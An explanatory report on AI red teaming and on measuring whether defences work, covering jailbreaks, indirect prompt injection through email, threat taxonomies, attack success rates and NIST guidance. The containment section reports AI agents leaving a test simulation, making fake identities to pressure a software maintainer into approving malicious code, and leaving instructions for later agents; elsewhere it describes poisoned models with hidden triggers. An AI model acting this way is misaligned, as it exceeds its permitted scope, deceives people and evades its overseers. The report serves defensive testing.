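# Red-teaming AI systems and measuring whether defences work

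## What AI red teaming is and what its results are used for

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with permission, to find out how it fails. The attackers may be the developer's staff, outside specialists, members of the public in a competition, or other AI models. They try to make the system produce material that its developer forbids, leak private data, or act against its user. Developers use the results to fix weaknesses, decide whether a system is ready for release, and find out whether a defence works. A defence is anything a developer adds to a system to stop attacks or limit their harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this a "mitigation", and other bodies call it a "safeguard" or "control".

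### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s or earlier. Computer security adopted the practice later. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems and report the weaknesses they found, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts to do much the same job.

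When *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming for AI, red teaming was already an established practice. Security experts or members of an organisation plan and carry out attacks on that organisation's own systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and a "blue team" may respond. The paper left open which skills it takes to undermine an AI system and how many people have them. The value of a test result still depends on the answers, because a system that resists a casual attacker may not resist a paid team. AI red teaming remained a specialist interest until the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, according to Majumdar and colleagues, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red teaming exercise up to that point.

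People in the field still disagree about how much AI red teaming covers. Majumdar and colleagues report a working definition of it as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. They think practice under that definition has become too narrow. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds the system and should cover the organisation and its users as well as the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming and argues that AI red teams would test more thoroughly if they also considered the non-AI parts of a system.

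Both complaints bear directly on measurement. A hypothetical assistant built on a language model can read a user's email and files and send messages. The model might follow a malicious instruction every time, while ordinary software around it blocks any message to an unknown address. Testing the model alone would then overstate the danger. It could also understate the danger if the model behaves well in a short chat but badly when it has forty attachments to read and can send email.

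AI testers also have a technical reason for talking so much about how often attacks work. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, point out that the statistical nature of machine learning opens routes of attack that traditional software does not have. A conventional program with a flaw tends to fail the same way each time, and an engineer can often find the faulty line and correct it. A language model has no such line to correct, and it usually chooses its words partly at random, so an attack may fail twice and work on the third try.

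### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most current testing concerns two problems. The first is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. Suppose a developer has forbidden its assistant to write poetry. A user asks for a sonnet and is refused. The user then asks for a scene from a play in which a character recites a sonnet, and the assistant writes the scene with the sonnet in it. This failure is harmless, but testers look for the same kind of failure where the forbidden material is dangerous, such as help with a weapon.

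Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats an attacker's instructions as legitimate. It is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in data that the model reads. Suppose the user of the invented assistant asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, tells AI assistants to end every summary with a fact about penguins. The assistant adds the fact, so the stranger has steered it without ever having access to it. If the message had instead asked for a copy of the latest contract, and the assistant had sent it, the result would have been theft. It would also have been an instance of agent hijacking, which is indirect prompt injection that makes an AI agent, a system able to act through tools, carry out the attacker's task. The weakness exists because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text,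 with no reliable boundary between instructions it should follow and content it should only read.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants to break the developer's rules, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is normally the victim and the attacker may never see the assistant's reply. A good result on one problem is therefore little evidence of a good result on the other. For example, a filter that screens what users type does nothing about text that arrives in an attachment. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues blurs the distinction by using "prompt injection" broadly enough to list it under misuse by users. NIST (2026) has released a draft successor, centred on agents, for comment until 18 December.

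### The parts of a test

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* offers a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. What is the artifact under evaluation? Which threat model (who attacks, what they want, and what access and resources they have) does the exercise probe? Which vulnerability is it meant to find, and what counts as success? A test of a defence needs a little more, since somebody has to rule on each attempt and turn the rulings into a number. The invented assistant again, with invented figures:

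| Part | What it is | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The exact system under attack, with its tools and permissions | The assistant, able to read mail and files and to send mail |
| Attacker | Who attacks, with what access, knowledge and time | A stranger who can email the user and knows nothing of the defence |
| Goal | What the attacker tries to bring about | A dummy file reaches the stranger's address |
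| Defence | What the developer has added to stop this | A filter that looks for instructions to the assistant in incoming mail |
| Judge | The person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded | A program that searches the log of sent mail for the file |
| Score | The number that sums up the judge's decisions | 6 successes in 50 attempts, or 12% |

A change in any row can change the score in the last row. The judge is the easiest row to overlook. Suppose that in four of the 44 failed attempts, the assistant attached the file to a draft addressed to the stranger, then waited for the user's approval. The program finds nothing in the sent mail and records four failures. A human reviewer who reads the drafts might record four successes, which would raise the score to 10 in 50, or 20%, even though the assistant did exactly the same things. This kind of score is usually called the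 attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts. Two rates are comparable only if the other five parts are comparable.

### Discovery and measurement

Red teams do two different jobs, and much confusion comes from treating the results of one as results of the other.

In discovery, the team wants to learn whether a weakness exists, and one success is enough to show that it does. If the developer believes that no stranger can extract a file from the assistant, a single extracted file disproves this, however many attempts it took and however odd the method. The team should therefore go wherever the system looks weakest, drop approaches that fail, and share techniques as it works. A failed search shows much less, because a more skilled team might still find a weakness.

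In measurement, the team wants a rate that can support a decision or a comparison, such as between this version and the last one, or between the assistant with and without the filter. The habits that help discovery make this harder. The team has to fix the goals, the number of attempts and the judge's rule in advance, spend comparable effort on both sides of the comparison, and count failures as carefully as successes. A talented attacker may find this dull, because it can require trying the same approach dozens of times after it has already worked.

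The number of weaknesses a red team finds is not a rate, so comparing counts from before and after a defence is added can mislead. In an invented example, a red team spends ten days on an assistant and reports twelve weaknesses. The developer adds a filter, and the team returns for two days and reports three. The count has fallen by 75%, but the number found per day has risen from 1.2 to 1.5. Even the daily figures are poor evidence, because teams tend to find the easy weaknesses first and this team had already practised on the assistant. The twelve original findings were still real and worth repairing.

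Developers can reuse each attack that a red team finds as a test case for later versions of the system. This takes little effort and lets them track how many of the known attacks still work. But if they fix exactly those cases, that number will fall whether or not new attacks work.

A third use of red teaming is reassurance. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that companies often advertise new products as red-teamed, and that the practice calms the public, governments and investors. The US federal government once used the same language in an order, since rescinded, about sharing the results of red-team safety tests. Majumdar and colleagues report a worry among researchers that some red teaming is more a performance than a way to reduce risk. The worry seems fair when a company announces the testing but leaves out the results, because readers don't learn what weaknesses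 were found or how often attacks succeeded, and so can't tell whether anything improved.

### Risk, and who has to decide about it

A score matters because somebody has to act on it. The best-known American scheme for such decisions is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary document that the agency released in January 2023 and is now revising. It sorts the work into four functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibility and settles how much risk it is willing to bear.
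- Map: it establishes what the system is for, who will use it, and what could go wrong.
- Measure: it analyses, tests and monitors the risks that it mapped.
- Manage: it ranks those risks, decides what to do about each, and plans for incidents.

Red teaming mainly serves Measure. The outcomes that NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists under that heading include regular assessment of whether existing controls are effective, tests in conditions similar to those of actual use, a check on whether the metrics themselves are any good, and evaluations of safety, security and resilience. Red teaming also serves Map when it finds an attack nobody had thought of, because that adds a risk to the list. The results then go to Manage, where the organisation decides whether deployment should proceed and whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each risk, and documents the risks that remain. Errors in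 Measure affect these decisions. If the assistant scored 3% only because the attackers were inexperienced, its developer will accept a greater risk than it realises.

This report often refers to two government bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The UK AI Security Institute is its British counterpart, with about eight times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI's newest documents use a different name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace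 "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". ABC News also reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although NIST still lists new draft guidance from it.

What these bodies and the developers ultimately care about is risk, and a red team's score is not a risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines risk as a composite of the probability that an event will occur and the magnitude of its consequences. The definition does not prescribe a way to combine the two. The simplest is to multiply them, and for attacks it helps to split the probability into how often people try and how often a try succeeds:

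expected harm per year = attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed × harm per success

A red team's score can inform only the middle term, and only as far as the test resembles real attempts. NIST cautions that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks in real use, and that people can oversimplify metrics or game them.

As an invented example, suppose strangers attack the assistant's users 1,000 times a year, 20% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $50. The expected harm is $10,000 a year. The filter cuts the success rate to 10%, so if nothing else changes, expected harm falls to $5,000 and the lower score does mean lower risk. But suppose the developer, encouraged by the result, now lets the assistant make payments, and each success costs $500. The expected harm is then $50,000, five times the original figure, even though the score has halved. The measured success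 rate can also mislead if the filter stops the attacks in the test and real attackers switch to others. A lower score after adding a defence is therefore sometimes good evidence that the defence has made people safer and sometimes no evidence at all, and anyone who relies on such tests has to be able to tell which.

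## Using a threat taxonomy to plan the tests

No red team can try every attack, and its choice of attacks limits what it can conclude from the score. A team that chooses by habit will mostly test the attacks its members already know how to carry out. A threat taxonomy, an ordered list of attack types, helps the team notice which types it is about to leave out.

### NIST's five questions

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, suppose a stranger emails the user of the invented assistant, hoping the assistant will send back a copy of a contract.

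The system may be predictive, assigning labels or numbers as a spam filter does, or generative, producing content such as text or images. The assistant is generative, but the stranger's message may have to get past a spam filter first, so even this simple attack can involve both types.

An attack can take place during training or after deployment. Planting material in the data a model learns from is called "poisoning". Developers gather training data from all over the internet, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can sometimes buy one of the listed domains and replace its content. The stranger with the email uses a simpler attack on a deployed system.

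For generative AI, the taxonomy lists four goals:

- Availability: the attacker wants to stop other people from using the system, for instance with a message that keeps the assistant busy until it has used up its allowance.
- Integrity: the attacker wants the system to work against its purpose, for instance by telling the user that a cancelled meeting will go ahead.
- Privacy: the attacker wants restricted information, either about the model itself or from the data it can reach. The stolen contract belongs here.
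- Misuse: the attacker wants to get round the developer's restrictions on what the system may produce. Jailbreaks belong here.

Each goal and each class of attack has an identifier. The goals run from NISTAML.01 for availability to NISTAML.04 for misuse. Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, appears under availability, integrity and privacy because the same technique can serve all three. A developer's report of having tested "prompt injection" is therefore not very informative unless it names the goal. The identifiers make the goal easy to record, but NIST has flagged an error on the first page of its index, so a team should check them before copying them into a plan.

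An attacker's capabilities are defined by what the attacker can control. Someone with query access, such as the user who wants a forbidden sonnet, can type requests to the model. Someone with resource control can change a document, web page or message that the model will read. The stranger has only resource control. An attacker may also control some of the training data, or the model itself, for example because the developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

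Finally, attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to see how the system performs in the worst case, including when the attacker knows its defences. The stranger probably starts with black-box knowledge, but if anyone can subscribe to the assistant, the stranger can practise on a private copy for weeks before sending the email. A test that gives the attacker one blind attempt would then be too easy on the defence.

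Supply chain attacks have their own identifier, NISTAML.05. Developers often build on models made by other companies, and an attacker can offer a model with a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such triggers survived further training, including safety training. A poisoned model may pass every red-team test that doesn't contain the trigger.

The taxonomy excludes ordinary computer attacks, which other classifications cover. For example, it does not cover a thief who guesses the user's password and reads the mailbox directly, even though the user loses the same contract.

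### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

NIST's categories describe whole attacks, while ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, breaks attacks into steps. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional computer security, and sorts what attackers do into tactics (the purpose of a step, such as getting access to a model) and techniques (the ways of achieving it). MITRE (2023) says the contents come from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams. One case study covers an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million.

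Breaking attacks into steps helps a defender see where to intervene. After incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight, MITRE staff mapped the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the mapping revealed "chokepoint" techniques the attackers relied on. A red team with little time might test these techniques first.

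ATLAS also helps testers judge which threats are real. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), each technique now has a maturity level that reflects the evidence for its use. "Feasible", for example, means someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones.

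OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, has updated its list of the ten most critical risks for applications built on language models (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the top three as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which roughly means that a system has more power to act than is safe. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said that contributors to this edition tested their expert judgement against thousands of real incidents. That is a real improvement on a poll of experts, but incident records over-represent attacks that somebody noticed, and a user whose assistant quietly forwards a contract, for example, may never report it.

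Some of the ten entries aren't attacks. Excessive agency is a design fault, and misinformation needs no attacker. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), puts "agent goal hijack" first, citing the EchoLeak case, in which hidden prompts turned AI assistants into channels for stealing data.

The three fit together reasonably well for planning. A tester can make a table with NIST's attacker goals as rows and attacker capabilities as columns, use ATLAS to find the steps an attacker might take within each cell, and use the OWASP ranking to check which cells deserve the most attention.

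### From a table of threats to one test

The first step in planning tests for the hypothetical assistant is to list its assets, meaning anything an attacker might want to take, spoil or use. These are the contents of the mailbox and files, the ability to send mail in the user's name, the user's trust in the summaries, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, the model's rules about forbidden material, and the service itself, which costs money to run.

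The team then makes a table of the attacker's goals against the routes an attacker could use to reach the assistant. In this invented case, the routes are the chat window, incoming email, files, and add-ons written by other companies. Each cell below shows likelihood and harm scores, both from 1 to 3, and their product. A dash marks a cell the team has struck out.

| Goal | Chat window | Incoming email | Files | Add-ons |
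|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | – | Message that ties up the assistant: 2 × 1 = 2 | File that does the same: 1 × 1 = 1 | Add-on that stalls: 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Integrity | – | False summary, or mail sent in the user's name: 3 × 2 = 6 | The same, from a shared file: 2 × 2 = 4 | Add-on that alters results: 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Privacy | User extracts the hidden instructions: 3 × 1 = 3 | Private file goes to a stranger: 3 × 3 = 9 | The same, from a shared file: 2 × 3 = 6 | Add-on that copies what it reads: 1 × 3 = 3 |
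| Misuse | Jailbreak: 3 × 2 = 6 | – | Jailbreak placed in a file: 2 × 2 = 4 | – |

The two dashes under the chat window are there because only the user can type in it, and the assistant has no permissions beyond the user's own. A user who disrupted or misled the assistant would harm only themselves. The developer doesn't let add-ons change the model or its restrictions, which rules out misuse through add-ons.

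The team kept misuse through files in the plan because files can come from the user as well as from strangers. A user can write a jailbreak into a document and ask the assistant to follow it, and a filter that reads only the chat would miss it. The same attack works if users email themselves the jailbreak, and the team struck out that cell only because it would repeat the test with files. A team should write down its reason for each dash, since a change to the product can make the reason false. For example, if the developer later lets colleagues share one assistant, a user could harm a colleague through the chat.

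The scores are rough judgements. Email gets a 3 for likelihood in most rows because anyone can send one, whereas a shared file usually needs the user to accept it. A 6 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 3, and the short scale hides some large differences. An email attack reaches one user, while a corrupted add-on could reach every user who has installed it, yet both get at most a 3 for harm. The team might reasonably test the add-ons early despite their low scores. NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover how much risk to accept, because Vassilev and colleagues think that depends too much on the organisation and the use.

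The highest score belongs to the theft of a private file by email. In NIST's terms, this is a deployment-stage attack on a generative system, by someone with resource control, for the goal of privacy compromise. To turn the cell into a test, the team has to settle several things before the first attempt:

| Decision | The invented plan |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | A dummy file containing a unique string reaches any address other than the user's |
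| Access and knowledge | Testers can email the user and practise on their own copy of the assistant, but can't see the user's screen or the filter's settings |
| Budget | Two testers, five days of preparation, $500 of model use |
| Number of attempts | The ten best messages from the preparation, 20 times each, for 200 attempts |
| Stopping rule | Run all 200 attempts whatever the results, but halt at once if any message leaves the test network |

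The unique string makes the judge's task simple, because it would not otherwise appear in outgoing mail. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, uses the same device, a "canary token", when testing agents through conversation. It also limits spending and sets rules for when to stop, since a long conversation with a hosted agent can be expensive.

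The rule for when to stop testing can change the measured success rate even when the attacks stay the same. Stopping at the first success is suitable for finding an attack that works, but not for measuring how often it works. Suppose an attack works one time in ten, and a team keeps trying until it succeeds, then reports one divided by the number of attempts. The team reports 100% if it succeeds on the first attempt and 50% if it succeeds on the second. If attempts are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the average reported rate is *p* × ln(1/*p*) / (1 − *p*), or about 26% when the true rate is 10%.

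Other cells need other kinds of test. Yang and colleagues group the ways into an agent into four layers, and argue that each needs its own kind of evidence: the infrastructure the agent runs on, the tools and protocols it connects to, its behaviour as an agent, and the underlying model. For example, a scanner can use fixed rules to find a server with a known flaw, but not to decide whether a model has been jailbroken. The team would learn more about the add-ons in the invented table by reading their code and tool descriptions than by sending 200 emails.

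### Who attacks, and under what rules

Internal testers know how the system works, can read its logs and can retest it soon afterwards. They may also share the assumptions of the people who built it, and their employer has an interest in a good result. External testers are better placed to disagree with the developer, provided it gives them enough access to find problems. Government testers can bring national security information into their assessments, which private testers usually can't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in 2024 that this ability is unique to state-backed evaluators.

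Whether to use experts or a crowd depends on the cell being tested. Many people with different habits may find more jailbreaks than three specialists who think alike, but it may take a doctor to judge whether a forbidden answer about medicine is dangerous. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods. The testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and the time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. A finding of "no serious weaknesses" would mean very different things at opposite ends of those ranges.

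Published work now mostly uses automated attacks (190 of the 228 cases, with the other 38 manual), but companies may work differently in private. In a common arrangement, one model writes attacks, a second is the target and a third judges the results. Automation suits the 200 repetitions in the invented plan, because a human tester would get bored and careless. People are still useful for deciding what to try and for checking whether the judge model assessed the results correctly.

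Human and AI attackers both need rules of engagement that state what they may and may not do. For the invented assistant, the rules might allow attacks only on test accounts, forbid contact with anyone outside the team, and require a tester who comes across a real person's data to stop and report it. They should also name someone with the authority to halt the test. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red teamers often include rules of this kind. Instructions for AI attackers often state that the agent has no ethical constraints.

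### Keeping the test contained

In July 2026, a test at AISI showed that agents can act outside a simulation when the rules leave too much to them. To measure how well AI agents could hack, the institute set them a challenge on a simulated network, with access to the open internet and with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents left the simulation and took a total of 19 separate actions against real people and organisations.

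Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

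No agent had escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that the agents could download tools, and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to stay off outside systems, because that hadn't seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. This can't be the full explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

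The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network. It then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. No monitoring had been built to watch the test itself as it ran. AISI has since promised to add this, along with tighter network controls and checks that the intended solution works.

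Poor containment can also spoil the measurement. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Their runs were not independent of the earlier ones, so a success rate computed from all 122 runs would include some agents that had received help.

An assistant that can send email presents the same danger on a smaller scale. If a test attack gets it to forward a file to everyone in the address book, those addresses should not belong to real people. The invented plan should therefore use a private mail server, block all other connections by default, and restore the mailbox after every attempt. A person or program should watch the outgoing traffic while the test runs. Telling the assistant to stay within bounds is worth doing, but it can't be the main protection because the attack is meant to make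 the assistant ignore instructions.

Containment makes a test less realistic. AISI was still unsure when the agents had understood that their actions were real, and an assistant that notices it is on a fake network may behave better or worse than usual. That is a reason to make the fake network convincing, but not much of a reason to connect the test to the real one, particularly as AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

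### The wording of the instructions

Even after a team has settled all of this, rewriting the instructions to its red teamers can change its results. Feffer and colleagues tested how much these instructions matter. They took five sets from real exercises and had a model rewrite each one for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only the area, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added a particular weapon. One attacking model followed each set to produce 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five target models. Another model judged the replies, and 20,812 were usable.

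| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / at medium detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

More detailed instructions didn't raise the success rate overall, and against a well-guarded model they could lower it. Against GLM-5.2, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most specific ones 5.3%, apparently because naming a severe harm triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best. Definitions of harm lowered the success rate while examples raised it, although both make the target more concrete. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may prompt a refusal.

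The evidence is stronger for the effects of the area of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers controlled, than for those of examples and definitions, which came with the original five sets of instructions. Those sets also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. The attackers were models following instructions written for people, and people may respond differently. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as the attacker, and again with that model as the target. Together, the four properties explained only about 6% of the variation in whether individual attacks succeeded.

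That share is small, but it can still distort a comparison. Suppose a developer tests the old version of the assistant with instructions that include examples, and the new version with instructions that don't. If the difference in the table carried over, the success rate would fall by a third, from 21.7% to 14.4%, even if the assistant hadn't changed. Feffer and colleagues conclude that teams should publish their instructions, or at least describe them where the full text could help attackers. For the invented test, the team should write the instructions once, keep them with the plan and use them unchanged for every version it compares. When searching for new weaknesses, it has good reason to try several wordings.

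### What the table can't show

Critics have long complained that red teaming is too inconsistent to allow results to be compared. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argued in 2024 that the practice lacked structure and standards. Two years later, the review by Feffer and colleagues suggests that the problem persists. They observe that two exercises testing the same system for the same class of harm may use almost completely different instructions, and that some published accounts don't describe the instructions at all.

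A shared taxonomy makes test results easier to interpret, but not fully comparable. Thoughtworks has found that teams without a common vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise (*MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). If two developers report results for indirect prompt injection aimed at private data, a reader knows that they tested the same kind of attack. But if one reports 12% and the other 5%, the taxonomy can't show which assistant is safer, because one team may have spent two weeks testing and the other an afternoon.

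A taxonomy also contains only attacks that somebody has already described. Vassilev and colleagues call theirs a starting point and don't claim it is complete. ATLAS gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in the phase of work that ended in April 2026, and MITRE now updates it monthly, so a year-old table would have no cell for some of the attacks in the current version. A team can reserve part of its budget, perhaps one of the five days in the invented plan, for attacks that don't fit any cell.

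A system that passes a test in one cell of the taxonomy may still be vulnerable to other attacks in that cell. In conventional computer security, organisations colour in the ATT&CK techniques that their monitoring can detect, and may mistake a well-filled chart for good protection. *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a study of 144 detection rules for Windows by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, concluded that matching rules to techniques doesn't show how deep or how good the coverage is. An attacker can often perform one technique in several ways, and a rule may detect only one of them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which is part of MITRE, has since built a catalogue of these variants so that defenders can count them separately.

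The same thing can happen to the assistant. Suppose all ten messages in the invented test are in English, and the filter stops them in all 200 attempts. The team correctly marks the cell as tested, but it doesn't know whether the filter would stop a stranger's message in Portuguese, which belongs to the same cell.

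## NIST's approach to measurement and its first pilot

A taxonomy helps a team choose its attacks, but it leaves open what the resulting score should represent. NIST's work on measurement starts there. Taken together, its recent documents ask evaluators to work in roughly this order, shown here with the invented email assistant:

1. Name the concept. "Security" is too vague. For the assistant it might mean how rarely a stranger's email causes a private file to leave the account.
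2. Choose tests that bear on the concept. The 200 malicious emails do. A quiz about computer security doesn't, however well the assistant scores on it.
3. Collect the data, which means running the tests and having the judge rule on each result.
4. Combine the data openly. If the developer publishes one number for three tests, readers should be able to see how much each test contributed.
5. State the uncertainty. A rate of 12% from 50 attempts is a much rougher figure than 12% from 5,000.

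A team that looks at its data before defining what to measure can choose whichever concept makes its results look best. If the assistant gives away the file but apologises politely, its developer might decide afterwards that the test measured politeness.

### Guidance still in draft

NIST's umbrella term for this work is test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements of a particular use. If the assistant's filter blocks every phrase on its forbidden list, it passes verification, but it still fails validation if attackers don't use those phrases.

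The definitions of these terms aren't settled, and they were the first thing NIST asked for comments on when it published a draft framework in August 2026. The draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), sets out a four-stage method by which an organisation turns its own objectives into a customised assessment, or "TEVV-Athlon". "Events" and "Tools" test the system and produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The exercise with 200 emails would presumably be one Event among several. Because NIST wants the framework to fit everything from statistical models to agents, each organisation has to work out for itself which attacks, if any, belong in its assessment.

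An earlier draft, NIST AI 800-2, is more specific. The January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, limits it to automated benchmarks, in which a program typically gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. Its practices cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft applies to agents as well as language models. It focuses on what models can do and isn't a guide to adversarial testing, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. A team that replays 200 stored emails could therefore use much of the advice, but it would help less with testing against an attacker who reads the assistant's replies and changes tactics. NIST accepts that benchmarks can't meet every objective, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for other types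 of evaluation.

The official best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, also excludes safeguard and red-team testing. It leaves out the evaluation of agents as well, and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources. AI 800-2 is a draft about benchmarks, so a developer who wants to know how to attack an agent may not find the answer there.

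CAISI's next guideline, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was released as a draft on 24 November. It covers uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Uplift is relevant to the harm a successful jailbreak might cause, but not directly to how often jailbreaks succeed, so this guideline doesn't fill the gap either.

NIST's control overlays specify which defences an organisation should have, whereas evaluations measure whether those defences work. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of cybersecurity controls, which NIST derives by tailoring its general baselines. NIST plans five overlays, for language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The invented assistant would fall under the first and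 third.

None of these documents is final. Comments on AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026 and those on AI 200-2 on 6 October, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of either by early December. Comments on the uplift draft remain open until 22 February 2027. The overlays are further behind. NIST had hoped to release a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but the latest document is an annotated outline from January 2026 covering predictive AI. The project's most recent change was a new name in October, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*.

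### Television spoilers in place of secrets

NIST has, however, tried its approach on real applications. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) began in 2024 with a pilot, ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

The pilot tested applications at three levels: model testing with preset prompts, red teaming by people, and field testing, in which people use the application as they normally would. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) explains why one level isn't enough. Preset prompts are the easiest to scale up, but they can't capture how people interact with a system. Red teaming can find harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show whether people encounter that behaviour in regular use. Field testing can show this, but it needs many people, and NIST had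 envisaged several thousand in an ARIA field test.

Each application worked on one or more of three harmless scenarios, which stood in for more serious risks:

| Scenario | Ordinary use | What the red teamers sought | What it stands for | Preset prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Learn about a series without spoilers | Plot twists and endings | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information | 3 |
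| Meal Planner | Plan a meal that fits one's diet | Recipes with prohibited ingredients | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias | 8 |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip | Fictional places and faulty routes | Confident false statements | 5 |

Because the stand-ins use harmless information, such as the ending of *Friends*, red teamers don't need a security clearance, and NIST (2025) could print their instructions in full, which few developers do. In Pathfinder, one example of a red teamer's success is getting directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

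But the stand-ins are weak evidence about the dangers they represent. A developer may have spent months training its model to withhold instructions for a weapon and hardly any time training it to withhold spoilers for a sitcom, so the model could leak spoilers much more often than weapon instructions. The link between a nut in a recipe and harmful bias is even weaker. The scenarios are better suited to trying out a testing method than to estimating those risks.

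In the pilot, a "guardrail" specified both what an application could tell the user and what it had to withhold. An application could violate its guardrail by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. This rule is sensible because an application that refused every request would otherwise score perfectly. It also means that a violation in the results isn't necessarily a successful attack.

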